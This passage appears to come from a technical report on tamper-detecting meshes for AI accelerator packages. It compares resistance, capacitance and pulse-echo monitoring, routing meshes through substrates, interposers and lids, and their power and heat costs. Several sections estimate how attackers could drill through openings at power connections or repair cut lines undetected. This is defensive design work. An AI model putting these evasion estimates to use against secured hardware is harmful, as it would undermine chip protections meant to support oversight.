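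Using a more resistive metal does not by itself make the nick easier to detect, because the resistance of the nick and of the whole line increase in the same proportion. A metal whose resistance depends less on temperature would help. The resistance of some nickel-chromium alloys used in precision resistors changes by around 20 parts per million per degree, about 200 times less than copper's. With 1,000 zones made of such an alloy, the nick would have the same effect as a 1 °C change, so a monitor that corrected for temperature could plausibly detect it. Package makers pattern copper, though, so they would have to add another metal to their process.

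Traditional meshes deal with partial damage by using fragile lines. The IBM patent *Data protection by detection of intrusion into electronic assemblies* describes lines of conductive particles in a matrix that falls apart when someone removes it from its backing. An attacker who tries to expose or scrape such a line is likely to break it, and a break is easy to measure. Copper is tough and ductile, so copper lines lack this advantage. The designer of a fine copper mesh should rely on it only to detect severed lines, and choose the line width accordingly.

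### Capacitance between crossing lines

Two conductors separated by insulation form a capacitor. A capacitive monitor uses two layers of lines that cross each other, applies an alternating voltage to one layer and measures the current that reaches the other. Cutting a line changes the capacitance by disconnecting every crossing beyond the cut. A repair wire or a probe changes it too, even when the resistance stays almost the same. Immler and colleagues prefer capacitance partly because an attacker could measure a line's resistance and put a matching resistor in its place, but would find it much harder to imitate many tiny capacitances.

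Each of the flexible cover's two layers has 16 long lines, or electrodes, which makes 256 pairs with one electrode from each layer. The electrodes in each pair cross about 1,800 times and have a capacitance of around 50 pF between them. Grounded copper sheets above and below shield the electrodes from outside interference.

The circuit detects much smaller differences by driving two neighbouring electrodes at once with equal and opposite sine waves at 33.3 kHz. Their currents cancel in the receiving electrode, apart from a remainder of ωVΔC, where ω is 2π times the frequency, V is the voltage amplitude and ΔC is the difference between the two capacitances. This gives 128 differential readings. One crossing contributes about 27 fF (a femtofarad is a thousandth of a picofarad) and the noise in a single reading is 1.7 fF, so the circuit can detect the loss of one crossing out of 1,800.

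The monitor measures all 256 capacitances individually, with noise of about 30 fF, and checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits. Neighbouring electrodes can carry separate signals, so a bridge between two of them produces a voltage on an electrode that should have none.

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers to see how much they vary, then drilled into several. They first had to switch off the check for broken lines, which would have detected the holes on its own. In one cover, a single 300 µm hole changed 127 of the 128 differential readings enough to corrupt the key the device derives from them. In another, a hole nearer the middle of an electrode changed 47 readings that much.

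They also tested damage whose effects might cancel out. A 330 µm hole that cut both electrodes of a driven pair reduced the change in that pair's readings from more than 130 fF to about 50 fF, still far above their 6.6 fF threshold for damage. The hole was also detectable in the individual capacitances.

Repaired holes were the hardest test. The team drilled a 5 mm hole and reconnected the four severed electrodes with very thin copper wire, but 18 differential readings were still wrong. After a similar repair to a 300 µm hole, eight were wrong. The individual capacitances changed clearly in both cases. The 5 mm test favoured the attacker, because the team repaired one layer from the inside before fitting the cover.

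The temperature tests put one circuit and three covers through a range of −20 to +60 °C. The software subtracted the average of each group of readings, which removed most of the drift and left less than 1.7 fF in the group reported in detail. Some covers were also aged at up to 110 °C and in hot, humid air. Most readings then returned to within about 0.4 fF of their original values, except in unsecured flaps.

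These results are good evidence that measuring capacitance can expose holes and simple repairs in a cover of this size. They are weaker evidence for an accelerator, which runs hotter than 60 °C. The designers also attacked their own cover, using only the tools they had. For example, they had no laser that could cut the cover, so they could not try replacing a damaged piece with one from another cover.

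Finer lines would also weaken the signal. If the insulation stayed the same, a crossing of two 10 µm lines would contribute about 0.3 fF, and the 5 µm nick would remove around 0.06 fF. That is much less than either the noise or the remaining temperature drift, so measuring capacitance would not reveal the nick either. With 16 electrodes per layer over the 70 mm square, each electrode would have a resistance of 2.6 kΩ, compared with roughly 44 Ω in the cover. The signal would fade along lines this resistive, so a package would need more, shorter electrodes.

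### Echoes of a pulse

In time-domain reflectometry (TDR), the monitor sends a voltage pulse with a very sharp edge into one end of a line. Wherever the line or its surroundings change, part of the pulse reflects, and the delay of the echo gives the distance to that point. A cut end reflects nearly all of the pulse, a short circuit reflects it upside down, and a probe or a soldered wire sends back a smaller echo. *Active Tamper Detection Circuit Based on the Analysis of Pulse Response* (Vasile, Svasta and colleagues, 2017) proposed identifying tampering from the way a mesh responds to a pulse.

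Götte and Scheuermann made the method much cheaper and more precise. Their monitor uses less than €10 of standard parts, and its time resolution is better than 200 ps, a 25-fold improvement on earlier work. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) describes how an ordinary microcontroller does the timing and measurement, while a chip designed to boost HDMI video signals sharpens the pulse. A signal in a circuit board travels roughly 150 mm in a nanosecond, so in 200 ps it can travel out and back along about 15 mm of line.

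The test meshes were on four-layer circuit boards, with two meshes on each side. Götte and Scheuermann plugged about 120 specimens into the monitor board, one at a time. Each series of measurements included a calibration with the mesh disconnected, to distinguish echoes in the mesh from those in the monitor itself. A simple classifier then checked the pattern of echoes for changes. It detected every attack in the tests, including touching a line with an oscilloscope probe and soldering fine wires to it.

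According to Hackaday, the monitor could also tell apart copies of the same mesh, so an attacker could not simply swap in another copy. But it picked up temperature changes too. It erases the data only if enough successive measurements differ from the stored pattern, which makes false alarms less likely but delays the response. Hackaday adds that a very skilled attacker with custom equipment might still get past the monitor.

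The team has published its circuit designs, code and raw data, and the journal's artifact review awarded them its "Functional" badge. The monitor missed no attacks in the laboratory, which is encouraging. But an accelerator would also need a very low rate of false alarms over years of rapid heating and cooling, and that would take much longer to test.

Fine package wiring poses another problem for reflectometry, because its resistance weakens the pulse. The lines in the example mesh have a resistance of 172 Ω per metre. If the ratio of voltage to current in the pulse is 50 Ω, a common value, resistance reduces an echo from L metres away to e^(−172L/50) of its strength. About 3 per cent would be left from 1 m away, and 0.1 per cent from 2 m. Reflectometry could therefore cover perhaps a metre of line at a time, so the example mesh would need about 250 zones.

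This method would also miss the 5 µm nick. The nick is several thousand times shorter than the monitor's 15 mm resolution, and by a rough estimate it would reflect less than a ten-thousandth of the pulse. In a package, reflectometry is useful for detecting probes and repair wires that a resistance measurement would miss.

### A monitor on the compute die or beside it

In both studies the monitor sat on a circuit board. A monitor on a compute die or a small companion die would need only millimetres of wiring to reach the nearest part of the mesh. Short wiring adds less stray capacitance and fewer unwanted echoes. A die in such a package also has thousands of contacts, so connecting to hundreds of zones is more practical than through a cable or connector.

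Power is plentiful while the accelerator is running. The capacitance circuit that Immler and colleagues built draws about 0.6 W, or 0.05 per cent of a B200's maximum power. The monitor would also take up little silicon. Thales says its resistance monitor occupies less than 0.1 mm² in a 65 nm process, about 0.01 per cent of the largest possible compute die. A capacitance or TDR monitor with hundreds of inputs would be larger but would still fit on the die.

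Electrical noise would be much worse inside the package than on a laboratory bench. The currents in the capacitance measurement are at most a few nanoamperes, while more than a thousand amperes flow through the package and vary constantly with the workload. The monitor can reject most of this interference by measuring only at the frequency it transmits. It can also average more readings, change frequency, or measure when the chip is briefly idle. Grounded shields above and below the mesh would help too, but they would use up wiring layers.

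Heat affects the monitor as well as the mesh, because amplifiers and voltage references drift with temperature. Thales specifies its block for silicon at up to 125 °C, which suggests that a simple resistance monitor could work on a hot die. The more sensitive methods have not yet been shown to do so. In their ageing tests, Immler and colleagues heated only the covers and kept the measuring circuit outside.

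A companion die could avoid some of these problems. It could use an older manufacturing process that suits precise analogue circuits, sit away from the hottest silicon, and have a separate power supply that stays on when the accelerator is off. But then the compute die must be able to detect whether the companion die is still working. Immler and colleagues solve the same problem with two signals that their monitor sends continuously, one of which pulses at a randomly chosen frequency. If either signal goes wrong, the main system erases its secrets, so cutting the connection has the same effect as triggering the alarm. A monitor on the compute die doesn't need this link, but the accelerator's designers would have to fit sensitive analogue circuits into a process optimised for fast digital logic.

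The monitor also has to react before an attacker can reach it or the circuit that erases the keys. A drill advancing at 1 mm per second would take 0.7 seconds to get from the back of an HBM stack to the wiring at the bottom. A resistance monitor that responds in 100 µs is thousands of times faster than the drill. A full set of differential capacitance readings takes 38 ms, which is still fast enough. Immler and colleagues estimate that measuring all the receiving electrodes at once would cut this to under 5 ms. Some tools, such as lasers, are much faster than a drill, which is a reason to run a quick check for broken lines alongside the slower, more sensitive measurements.

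### When the power is off

While the accelerator is unplugged, a battery could keep only a very simple monitor running for long. Thales says its resistance monitor draws 4 µA, which a one-ampere-hour battery could in theory supply for 28 years, though the battery would wear out sooner. The capacitance circuit would drain the same battery in less than six hours. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue that battery power and sensitive measurement conflict for this reason, and they favour keys that the device derives from the enclosure.

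To reconstruct such a key when the device starts, Immler and colleagues average ten sets of readings, which takes 384 ms. Readings vary a little with noise and temperature, so the device has to correct some errors, but the same correction could hide a small amount of damage. The margin between the two is narrow. In the temperature tests, usually no more than three to five of the 128 readings were wrong, while the repaired 300 µm hole left eight wrong. Those eight readings contain only about 28 bits of unpredictable information, so an attacker who obtained all the others could find the key by trying a few hundred million combinations, which a computer can do quickly.

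## Can a mesh be routed through the organic substrate?

Substrate makers can already print lines fine enough for a mesh, but each power and data connection needs an opening in the mesh. With a single mesh layer, an attacker could make a hole more than 100 µm wide at any of several thousand connections without cutting a line. A second layer could cover these openings if the connections shift sideways between the two layers. By a rough calculation, the sideways shifts would waste only a few watts, but the mesh would add several copper layers to the substrate and make the fastest data connections harder to design.

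### How a substrate is built, and where a mesh would go

To make a substrate, the manufacturer drills holes through the copper-clad core, lines them with copper, and builds up the thinner layers on both sides. The best-known insulator for these layers is Ajinomoto build-up film, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The manufacturer presses a sheet of the film onto the board, laser-drills small holes for the vias, and covers the surface with a light-sensitive coating. Light transfers the wiring pattern to the coating, and copper plating fills the pattern. The manufacturer repeats these steps for each layer.

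A mesh layer would be another wiring pattern, made on the same machines as the substrate's other wiring. The patent application *Embedded Package Security Tamper Mesh* (2015) proposes a mesh in the substrate under the die to protect against attacks from below, and states that normal manufacturing techniques can produce it. However, it covers small security chips for devices such as card readers, on substrates of perhaps four layers. Those chips draw far less power than an accelerator, so the mesh needs far fewer openings for power connections.

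The best place for the mesh is near the bottom of the substrate, one copper layer above the pads for the solder balls. Almost all the substrate's wiring then lies inside the secure volume. An attacker who drills through the mesh must also get through most of the substrate, which gives the monitor circuit time to respond. An Intel drawing of one of its chip packages shows a substrate 1.26 mm thick, so a drill advancing at 1 mm per second would need about a second to get from the mesh to the top.

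The area a mesh must cover is growing. TechSearch International (2025), which studies the packaging industry, lists AMD's MI300 accelerator at 77.5 × 62.5 mm and expects Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin Ultra to use a substrate 100 mm square. With lines and gaps of 15 µm, covering the substrate once would take about 160 m of line for the MI300 and about 330 m for Rubin Ultra.

### How much current has to cross the mesh

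The B200 draws 1,200 W at about 0.8 V, or 1,500 A. Its successor, Rubin, has a maximum power of 2,300 W and a more efficient setting of 1,800 W, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). If all of that power arrived at 0.8 V, the current would be 2,875 A at the maximum and 2,250 A at the lower setting. The memory runs at a higher voltage than the compute dies, so the true figures are somewhat lower, and 2,500 A is a reasonable round number for the full-power setting.

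Other estimates are similar. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) gives supply voltages of 0.6 to 0.8 V and cites projections of 2,000 A or more by 2028. *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era* (Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen, 2026), a white paper from Intel's contract manufacturing business, reports that accelerator packages already need several thousand amperes.

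If each solder ball carries 1 A, an assumed round figure, the package needs 2,500 balls to bring this current in and another 2,500 to return it to ground. An 80 mm square has room for about 6,400 balls spaced 1 mm apart, so power and ground would take nearly four-fifths of them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe the underside of such packages as so densely filled with balls that little space remains even for capacitors.

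### How many lines fit between the connections

On any copper layer, the mesh lines have to run between the pads of the connections that pass through it. Suppose the pads have diameter d and their centres are a distance P apart, known as the pitch. With lines of width w and gaps of width s, n lines fit between neighbouring pads if

n·w + (n + 1)·s ≤ P − d

There is one more gap than there are lines, because a gap must also separate the outermost line on each side from the pad. Texas Instruments (2015) uses the same four dimensions to calculate how many wires fit between pads on a circuit board.

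Nvidia doesn't publish its pad sizes, so these estimates rely on other packages. Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, lists pads of 0.45 or 0.5 mm for older packages with a 1.0 mm pitch. Intel's drawing shows a minimum pitch of 0.92 mm and openings of 0.5 mm in the protective coating over the pads. The copper often extends slightly under that coating, so the pads may be wider than the openings. The last two rows of the table use round figures for packages of this class.

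| Copper layer | Pitch | Pad diameter | Lines that fit at 15/15 µm | Lines that fit at 10/10 µm | Area taken by pads | Widest hole at a pad that severs no 15 µm line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solder-ball pads, Xilinx (smaller pads) | 1.0 mm | 0.45 mm | 17 | 27 | 16% | 510 µm |
| Solder-ball pads, Xilinx (larger pads) | 1.0 mm | 0.5 mm | 16 | 24 | 20% | 560 µm |
| Solder-ball pads, Intel | 0.92 mm | 0.5 mm | 13 | 20 | 23% | 560 µm |
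| One layer above the balls, one via per ball | 1.0 mm | 0.1 mm | 29 | 44 | 0.8% | 160 µm |
| Directly under the interposer | 130 µm | 80 µm | 1 | 2 | 30% | 140 µm |

The hole widths in the last column follow from the same geometry. A hole centred on a pad can remove the pad, plus the gap and most of the nearest line on each side, without severing either line, so the limit is d + 2s + 2w.

Many mesh lines fit between the solder-ball pads, but a hole half a millimetre wide could pass through any of the pads. Moving the mesh up one layer helps a lot, because vias are much narrower than solder balls. A power ball would probably need several vias in parallel. With four per ball, the via pads would still take up only about 3 per cent of the area, and if the vias were 250 µm apart, four 15 µm lines would fit between them.

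The mesh barely fits directly under the interposer. That area has room for more than 160,000 bumps at a 130 µm pitch, with a single 15 µm line between each pair of neighbours. The openings for the pads, including the gap around each one, take up 56 per cent of the area. This is another reason to put the mesh near the bottom of the substrate, where the connections are much farther apart.

The formula counts only the lines in the channels between rows of pads. Straight lines in these channels leave the rows uncovered, including the spaces between neighboring pads. With 0.5 mm pads at a 1.0 mm pitch, they would cover only half the area. The lines therefore have to bend into those spaces, or a second layer of lines has to cross the first at right angles, which would raise the coverage to three-quarters.

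Even one layer above the balls, a mesh would leave room at each via for a 160 µm hole, which is wider than the 100 µm holes that a package mesh should catch. Lines and gaps of 2 µm would still leave room for a 108 µm hole.

### Why a copper-filled opening is a weak point

A conductor fills each opening, so an attacker has to destroy a connection to get through. Damage to a data connection would often be obvious, because the link would have errors or stop working. But power connections work in parallel, so if one of 2,500 is destroyed, the others carry an average of 0.04 per cent more current, with most of the increase in the nearest ones.

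Losing one connection would have a tiny effect on the chip, and the accelerator would keep running normally. If each connection has a resistance of 1 mΩ and carries 1 A, for example, it drops 1 mV, and losing one would lower the voltage at the die by less than 1 mV. Zahner and colleagues give the usual tolerance as 5 to 10 per cent of the supply voltage, which is 40 to 80 mV at 0.8 V.

Smaller supplies have less margin for losing a connection. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Lateral and Vertical Power Delivery?* (2026) puts the number of secondary supplies at 40 to 50 for each main one. If a secondary supply arrives through a single ball, losing that ball cuts it off. But an attacker can choose where to drill and avoid those balls, since most of the others belong to the main supply and ground. If any connection is lost while the accelerator is switched off, the loss goes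 unnoticed until the accelerator next starts.

The chip could help protect the openings a mesh must have by measuring its own power network. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a sensor on one die that measures the impedance of the package's shared power network across a range of frequencies. Changes in the impedance can reveal tampering with the interposer or a neighbouring die. However, one missing connection among thousands would change the impedance very little, and capacitors inside the package would partly hide the change because they supply fast surges of current without using the solder balls. The sensor also works only while the chip has power.

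### IBM's mats, frames and shifted vias

Busby and colleagues address a milder version of this problem in a circuit board. Their electronics sit on top of the board under a metal cover lined with mesh. The lower part of the mesh is inside the board, in two or more full-area layers that they call mats.

Data lines enter the board from the side, run between two mats, and turn upwards only inside the protected area, where they pass through the upper mat to reach the electronics. No connection passes through the lowest mat, so someone drilling straight up from below always meets an unbroken layer first.

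Vias connect the mats to the monitor circuit. In the lowest mat, they rise from the borders between zones, where the lines begin and end. The vias and borders are potential weak points, so the design avoids lining them up from one mat to the next. The upper mat has zones of different sizes, which moves the borders, and a wiring layer between the mats shifts the vias sideways into the middle of the zones. A straight hole that passes through a border in one mat should then hit intact lines in the other.

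Each mat can have 20 to 40 or more zones, with perhaps four to eight lines in each. A mat with 30 zones and eight lines per zone would need 480 vias, two per line. Vias from the lowest mat have to pass through the mat above, so the mesh's own wiring creates some openings in that mat.

Further mesh layers, shaped like picture frames, sit above the mats around the edge of the protected area. They extend the secure volume upwards through the board to meet the cover. The lines in each frame overlap or double back where their ends meet, so there is no simple seam to drill through. One frame is turned 180° relative to the other to keep their contacts apart. The two mats have 30 zones each and the two frames have four each, so the monitor has 68 zones, which it can combine in bridge circuits in any arrangement. Frames could protect the edge of a package substrate in the same way, but the dies above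 it need a different kind of side wall, which Busby and colleagues make from vias.

They favour nickel-phosphorus for the lines because solder and conductive glue do not bond well to it, which makes it hard for an attacker to bridge two lines. The manufacturer starts with a film of the alloy under a sheet of copper and etches away the copper everywhere except at the contacts. Package makers normally plate copper into a pattern, so nickel-phosphorus lines would require a separate process for the mesh layers.

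### Two mesh layers in an accelerator substrate

An accelerator cannot have an unbroken lowest mat, because all its power would then have to enter from the side. A copper layer 15 µm thick has a resistance of about 0.075 mΩ between the edge of an 80 mm substrate and the area under the interposer. At 2,500 A, it would lose 0.19 V, and the ground layer would lose the same amount on the return path, for a total of nearly half the supply voltage. Even with four layers for power and four for ground, the loss would be about 235 W.

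The shifted vias are more useful. Busby and colleagues also apply their design to stacked chips, with power and ground passing "through or around or in between" the mats. They don't give currents or the number of connections. In an accelerator substrate, each power connection could pass through an opening in the lower mesh layer, run a short way sideways on a copper layer, and rise through an opening in the upper mesh layer.

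With via pads 100 µm across and lines 15 µm wide, offsetting the openings in one layer by 200 µm from those in the other would keep them from overlapping. A vertical hole that fits through an opening in one layer would meet the ordinary line pattern in the other. If the gaps are visible, that pattern catches every hole of 45 µm or more. Lines 30 µm wide, with a slightly larger offset, would catch holes of 90 µm. Two mesh layers could therefore meet the 100 µm target despite their thousands of openings, as long as the manufacturer keeps the layers well aligned.

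Drilling at an angle would not get around this. The mesh layers would be about 75 µm apart, so a hole joining two openings 200 µm apart would have to tilt about 70° from the vertical. At that angle, a 100 µm drill would cut a slot nearly 300 µm long in each layer, longer than either opening. This calculation covers only straight holes and undamaged lines, and a real substrate would need testing against a wider range of attacks.

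The sideways steps themselves would waste little power. A strip of copper 200 µm long, 200 µm wide and 15 µm thick has a resistance of about 1.15 mΩ. With 1 A in each of 5,000 connections, the strips would waste about 6 W in total, or 0.25 per cent of Rubin's maximum power. They would lower the voltage at the die by a little over 2 mV, a small part of the 40 to 80 mV that the chip tolerates.

Supplying the package at a higher voltage would reduce the number of openings in the mesh. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe a voltage converter that accepts up to 2.4 V and, at less than 100 µm thick, fits inside the substrate's build-up layers. Supplying 2,500 A at 0.8 V takes 2,000 W. If the converter is 90 per cent efficient, only about 930 A has to cross the mesh at 2.4 V, which requires just over a third as many power connections.

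Converting from 48 V inside the package would cut the current crossing the mesh from 2,500 A to under 50 A, but only if the converter sits above the mesh. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest putting the converter on the underside of the package as an easier first step, but the full 2,500 A would then still have to cross the mesh. Fitting a converter above the mesh may be difficult, because the vertical designs that Zahner and colleagues list, most of which start from 48 V, are at least 2.6 mm high, about twice the thickness of Intel's substrate.

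### Effects on power, signals and flatness

A manufacturer could make room for the mesh by giving up some of the substrate's power layers, but this would leave less copper to carry current. Zahner and colleagues explain that the resistance depends on the area, thickness and number of those layers. For example, if a substrate has eight power and ground layers and the mesh replaces two, the resistance to current flowing sideways rises by a third.

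At these currents, small increases in resistance matter. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that conventional power delivery loses 89 W to resistance for a 1 kW GPU and 2,222 W for a 5 kW one, because the loss grows with the square of the current. By the same rule, a 2.3 kW GPU would lose about 470 W, and each 1 per cent of extra resistance along the whole path would add nearly 5 W to the loss. Adding new layers for the mesh would therefore be better than taking over existing ones.

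The sideways steps between the mesh layers will also account for a larger share of the path's resistance as manufacturers move towards vertical power delivery, in which the voltage converters sit directly below the processor rather than beside it on the circuit board. Zahner and colleagues report that this can reduce the path's resistance to between 5 and 7 µΩ. The steps would add about 0.9 µΩ, or roughly 15 per cent.

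Mesh lines that pass close to power vias would also pick up electrical noise, because a changing current induces a voltage in nearby lines. According to Zahner and colleagues, the current in a GPU can change by 2,000 A or more per microsecond when the GPU goes from idle to full load. Putting each supply via next to a ground via would cancel much of this noise, because their currents flow in opposite directions.

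Fast data connections are harder to accommodate than power connections. A fast signal needs a continuous sheet of copper close to it to carry the return current, and a mesh of narrow lines does this poorly. One version of IBM's board therefore runs its data lines between two ground layers. With a mesh layer above and another below, this takes five copper layers.

Vias for fast signals are also a problem, because designers often leave a wide clearance around them to avoid reflections, whereas the mesh needs the smallest opening possible. Rubin's links to other accelerators use connections nominally rated at 400 gigabits per second, according to Chu and colleagues, and at such speeds small reflections matter. These signals carry little current, so a designer could bring them in sideways between the mesh layers, as IBM does, but the longer route would weaken them. The designer could instead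 accept wider openings for data than for power and shift the vias farther between layers.

New layers also affect the substrate's flatness. Copper, insulating film and silicon expand by different amounts when heated, so a substrate bends if the layers above and below the core do not match. Manufacturers therefore make the two sides nearly mirror images. Adding two mesh layers and a copper layer between them below the core would call for three more layers above it. At about 45 µm each, the six layers would add 0.27 mm, about a fifth of the thickness of Intel's substrate.

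The designer could use the extra layers above the core for power or ordinary wiring. Intel already plans to build capacitors and voltage converters into the layers of its substrates, which need space too. But the extra layers must also match the mesh in the amount of copper they contain. A mesh with lines and gaps of equal width is half copper, so a solid power layer would not balance it.

Packages this large are already difficult to keep flat. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia gave Rubin both a stiffener and a two-part lid to prevent warping. According to Semiconductor Engineering, layers that expand by different amounts can crack or separate as a package repeatedly heats and cools. If a crack broke a mesh line, the monitor could not easily distinguish it from an attack.

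### A mesh in the interposer

Putting the mesh in the interposer would leave the substrate outside the secure volume. Protecting the substrate matters less because it carries only power and the data entering or leaving the package, which needs encryption anyway. The unencrypted traffic between the compute dies and the HBM stays in the interposer. The mesh would have to be on the interposer's underside, below all the wiring that carries this traffic.

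Lines can be much finer there. Twelve 2 µm lines fit between 80 µm pads at a 130 µm pitch, compared with one 15 µm line. In a silicon interposer, the vertical connections can also be narrower. Busby and colleagues give diameters of 10 to 25 µm for vias through silicon. If the pads were no wider than the vias, the largest hole possible without severing a line would be about 33 µm. A single mesh layer could then meet the 100 µm target without any sideways steps.

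The disadvantage is that covering 2,800 mm² with 2 µm lines and gaps takes about 700 m of line. If the lines were also 2 µm thick, their total resistance would be about 3 MΩ, so the mesh would have to be divided into many short zones for monitoring. A defect anywhere in the mesh could ruin an expensive interposer. The interposer also has only a few wiring layers, and the links between the dies and the memory already use them heavily.

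IBM's design for stacked chips is little help here. An accelerator's interposer has to be inside the secure volume, but the version of IBM's design that includes an interposer places it outside, below the protected stack.

The monitor circuit could also be part of the interposer. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) describes an interposer with its own transistors that checks every memory request from the chips mounted on it and blocks any that break its rules. The team evaluated the design in simulation and produced a complete physical layout for a system with 64 small processor cores, but did not include a mesh. They point out that an older manufacturing process would be good enough for such an interposer. An older process would also suit a sensitive monitor circuit. In the B200, only the interposer's silicon bridges could hold transistors.

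Some accelerators have no full interposer. Intel's EMIB technology instead connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the top of the substrate. SemiAnalysis reports that Google is expected to use the latest version, EMIB-T, in the ninth generation of its own AI accelerator, the TPU. Memory traffic in such a package runs through the bridges, so the mesh has to be in the substrate beneath them.

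### Glass and moulded cores

Replacing the organic core with glass would mainly make the substrate more stable. Semiconductor Engineering reports that glass stays flat enough for packages larger than 120 × 120 mm and allows very fine wiring. Two mesh layers would be easier to keep aligned on a glass core, and a few extra layers would be less likely to bend it. Glass would not change the number of lines that fit between connections at a given pitch and pad size.

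Glass is also brittle. An equipment maker quoted in Semiconductor Engineering warns that cracks in glass interposers can break their circuits. This could help a mesh detect drilling, since a drill might crack the glass and break lines well away from the hole. But stress from normal heating could also crack the glass and set off a false alarm.

The SHIELD USA programme is working on a core made from moulding compound instead. ASU's target is vertical connections 20 µm apart through the core, which would require much narrower vias than today's substrates use. If the layers below the core had equally narrow vias, the mesh openings could be smaller too. The programme also plans to embed power-management chips in the substrate, so power could cross the mesh at a higher voltage and through fewer openings. These are research goals, so a mesh designed now would have to use ordinary organic layers.

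## Can a mesh sit in the lid or on the back of the die without blocking heat?

A mesh on top of the package needs no openings, but nearly all the chip's heat has to pass through it. The plastic film in a traditional flexible mesh would make the chip hundreds of degrees hotter. A micrometre or two of silicon oxide, a glass-like insulator that chipmakers already use, would add only one or two degrees. Researchers have built meshes on the backs of chips and inside the silicon, but only on chips far smaller and cooler than an accelerator.

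### A boundary inside or outside the cold plate

Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to get heat out of a secure enclosure. The enclosure's wall can run between the chip and the cold plate, in which case it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. Or the enclosure can contain the cold plate too. The coolant pipes could then pass through the wall, perhaps with a porous defensive layer in the flow, or the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop through a heat exchanger in the wall. For air-cooled chips, they suggest using a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inwards, and checking the foam's shape with radio signals.

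These ideas suit an enclosure around a circuit board or a server tray. A package has no room for a heat exchanger, and its cold plate has to stay removable. A package mesh therefore has to fit between the silicon and the cold plate, as part of the lid or the die.

### How much hotter a mesh would make the chip

A layer in the path of the heat adds a temperature difference of

ΔT = q·t/k

where q is the heat flux (power divided by area), t is the layer's thickness and k is its thermal conductivity. In the B200, 1,200 W leaving through about 1,600 mm² of silicon gives a flux of 0.75 W/mm². Polyimide, the plastic in flexible circuits, has a conductivity of about 0.2 W/m·K, so a 50 µm film would add about 190 °C. Silicon oxide conducts heat seven times better, at 1.4 W/m·K, and can be much thinner. A 5 µm layer would add about 3 °C.

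At its full 2,300 W, Rubin is harder to cool. According to SemiAnalysis, it has two compute dies of the largest printable size, about 1,716 mm² together, flanked by two input/output tiles. If all the heat left through the compute dies, the flux would be 1.34 W/mm², nearly 80 per cent higher than in the B200. The tiles and the memory produce some of that heat, so the average flux through the compute dies is lower, but the flux at the busiest parts of a die is well above the average.

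The table compares possible mesh layers with ordinary parts of the heat path. The conductivities are rounded typical values, and real joints add some resistance where the surfaces meet.

| Layer | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Added temperature at 0.75 W/mm² (B200) | Added temperature at 1.34 W/mm² (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyimide, 50 µm | 0.2 | 190 °C | 335 °C |
| Polyimide, 5 µm | 0.2 | 19 °C | 34 °C |
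| Silicon oxide, 5 µm | 1.4 | 2.7 °C | 4.8 °C |
| Silicon oxide, 1 µm | 1.4 | 0.5 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Copper lines covering half the area, 10 µm | 200 | 0.04 °C | 0.07 °C |
| Thermal grease, 50 µm | 5 | 7.5 °C | 13 °C |
| Indium solder, 200 µm | 80 | 1.9 °C | 3.4 °C |
| Silicon die, 700 µm | 120 | 4.4 °C | 7.8 °C |

The copper lines in a mesh barely raise the temperature, so the increase depends almost entirely on the insulation around them. On Rubin, 5 µm of oxide would raise the temperature more than a layer of indium solder would, and indium solder is one of the better materials for joining a die to a lid. A 1 µm layer of oxide would raise it much less and still insulate well enough, because 1 µm of good oxide withstands several hundred volts and monitoring the mesh takes only about one.

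Rubin's cooling liquid arrives at 45 °C, according to *Nvidia's direct-to-chip liquid cooling is a sustainability and a performance win* (Hale, 2026). If the transistors have to stay below an assumed limit of 95 °C, everything between them and the liquid can add only 50 °C in total. A 5 µm layer of oxide would use about a tenth of that, and 5 µm of plastic about two-thirds. A 50 µm plastic film would push the transistors past the limit even if the liquid arrived at 0 °C.

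Even a few degrees matter commercially. Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C* reports that the cooler could also raise performance by 15 per cent. If that gain came entirely from the lower temperature, a mesh that added 5 °C would reduce the chip's performance by about 7 per cent. Frore sells the cooler, so the true loss is probably smaller, but a designer would still have good reason to use 1 µm of oxide rather than 5 µm.

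### A mesh inside the lid

The easiest place for a mesh on top of the package is the part of the lid away from the dies, because little heat flows through it. In an 80 mm package, the interposer covers about 2,800 mm², which leaves 3,600 mm² of lid over the bare substrate. Even if 50 W flowed through that area, a 50 µm plastic film would add only about 3.5 °C there and would hardly affect the dies. A manufacturer could glue in a flexible circuit with lines as narrow as 25 µm. But this would protect only the outer part of the package, so an attacker could still go through the lid above the dies.

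Above the dies, the mesh lines need insulation on both sides because the lid is metal and the best materials for joining it to the silicon, such as indium solder and liquid metal, also conduct electricity. Two 1 µm layers of oxide would add about 2 °C on Rubin, which is probably acceptable. But they would be hard to make, because a lid is a stamped or machined metal plate, and its surface may be too rough for such a thin layer to cover without pinholes. Lid makers also have no process for patterning 10 µm lines.

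A separate piece of silicon could carry the mesh instead, since chipmakers can easily put fine lines and thin oxide on a polished wafer. *Embedded Package Security Tamper Mesh* proposes placing such a "mesh die" on top of the protected chip. In an accelerator, 100 µm of extra silicon would add only about 1 °C, but the joint beneath it would add more. Glue 10 µm thick with a conductivity of 1 W/m·K would add 13 °C, while indium solder would add about 3 °C.

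A lid mesh would also depend on the lid staying in place. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* describes large aluminium heat spreaders on the Rubin GPUs, about the size of those on Blackwell processors, the generation that includes the B200. But Nvidia has shown the B200 without a lid, and according to the report on Frore's cooler, large cloud companies are considering removing the lids from Rubin GPUs to cool them better. Removing the lid would set off a mesh built into it. In a package without a lid, the mesh above the dies has to go on the backs of the dies.

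A microchannel lid would change the problem by merging the lid and the cold plate, so that liquid flows through fine channels just above the silicon. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Liquid Cooling Revolution* describes this as a next-generation design for Rubin. For the later Rubin Ultra, *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) contrasts 0.1 mm microchannels with vapour chambers, which spread heat by boiling and condensing a liquid.

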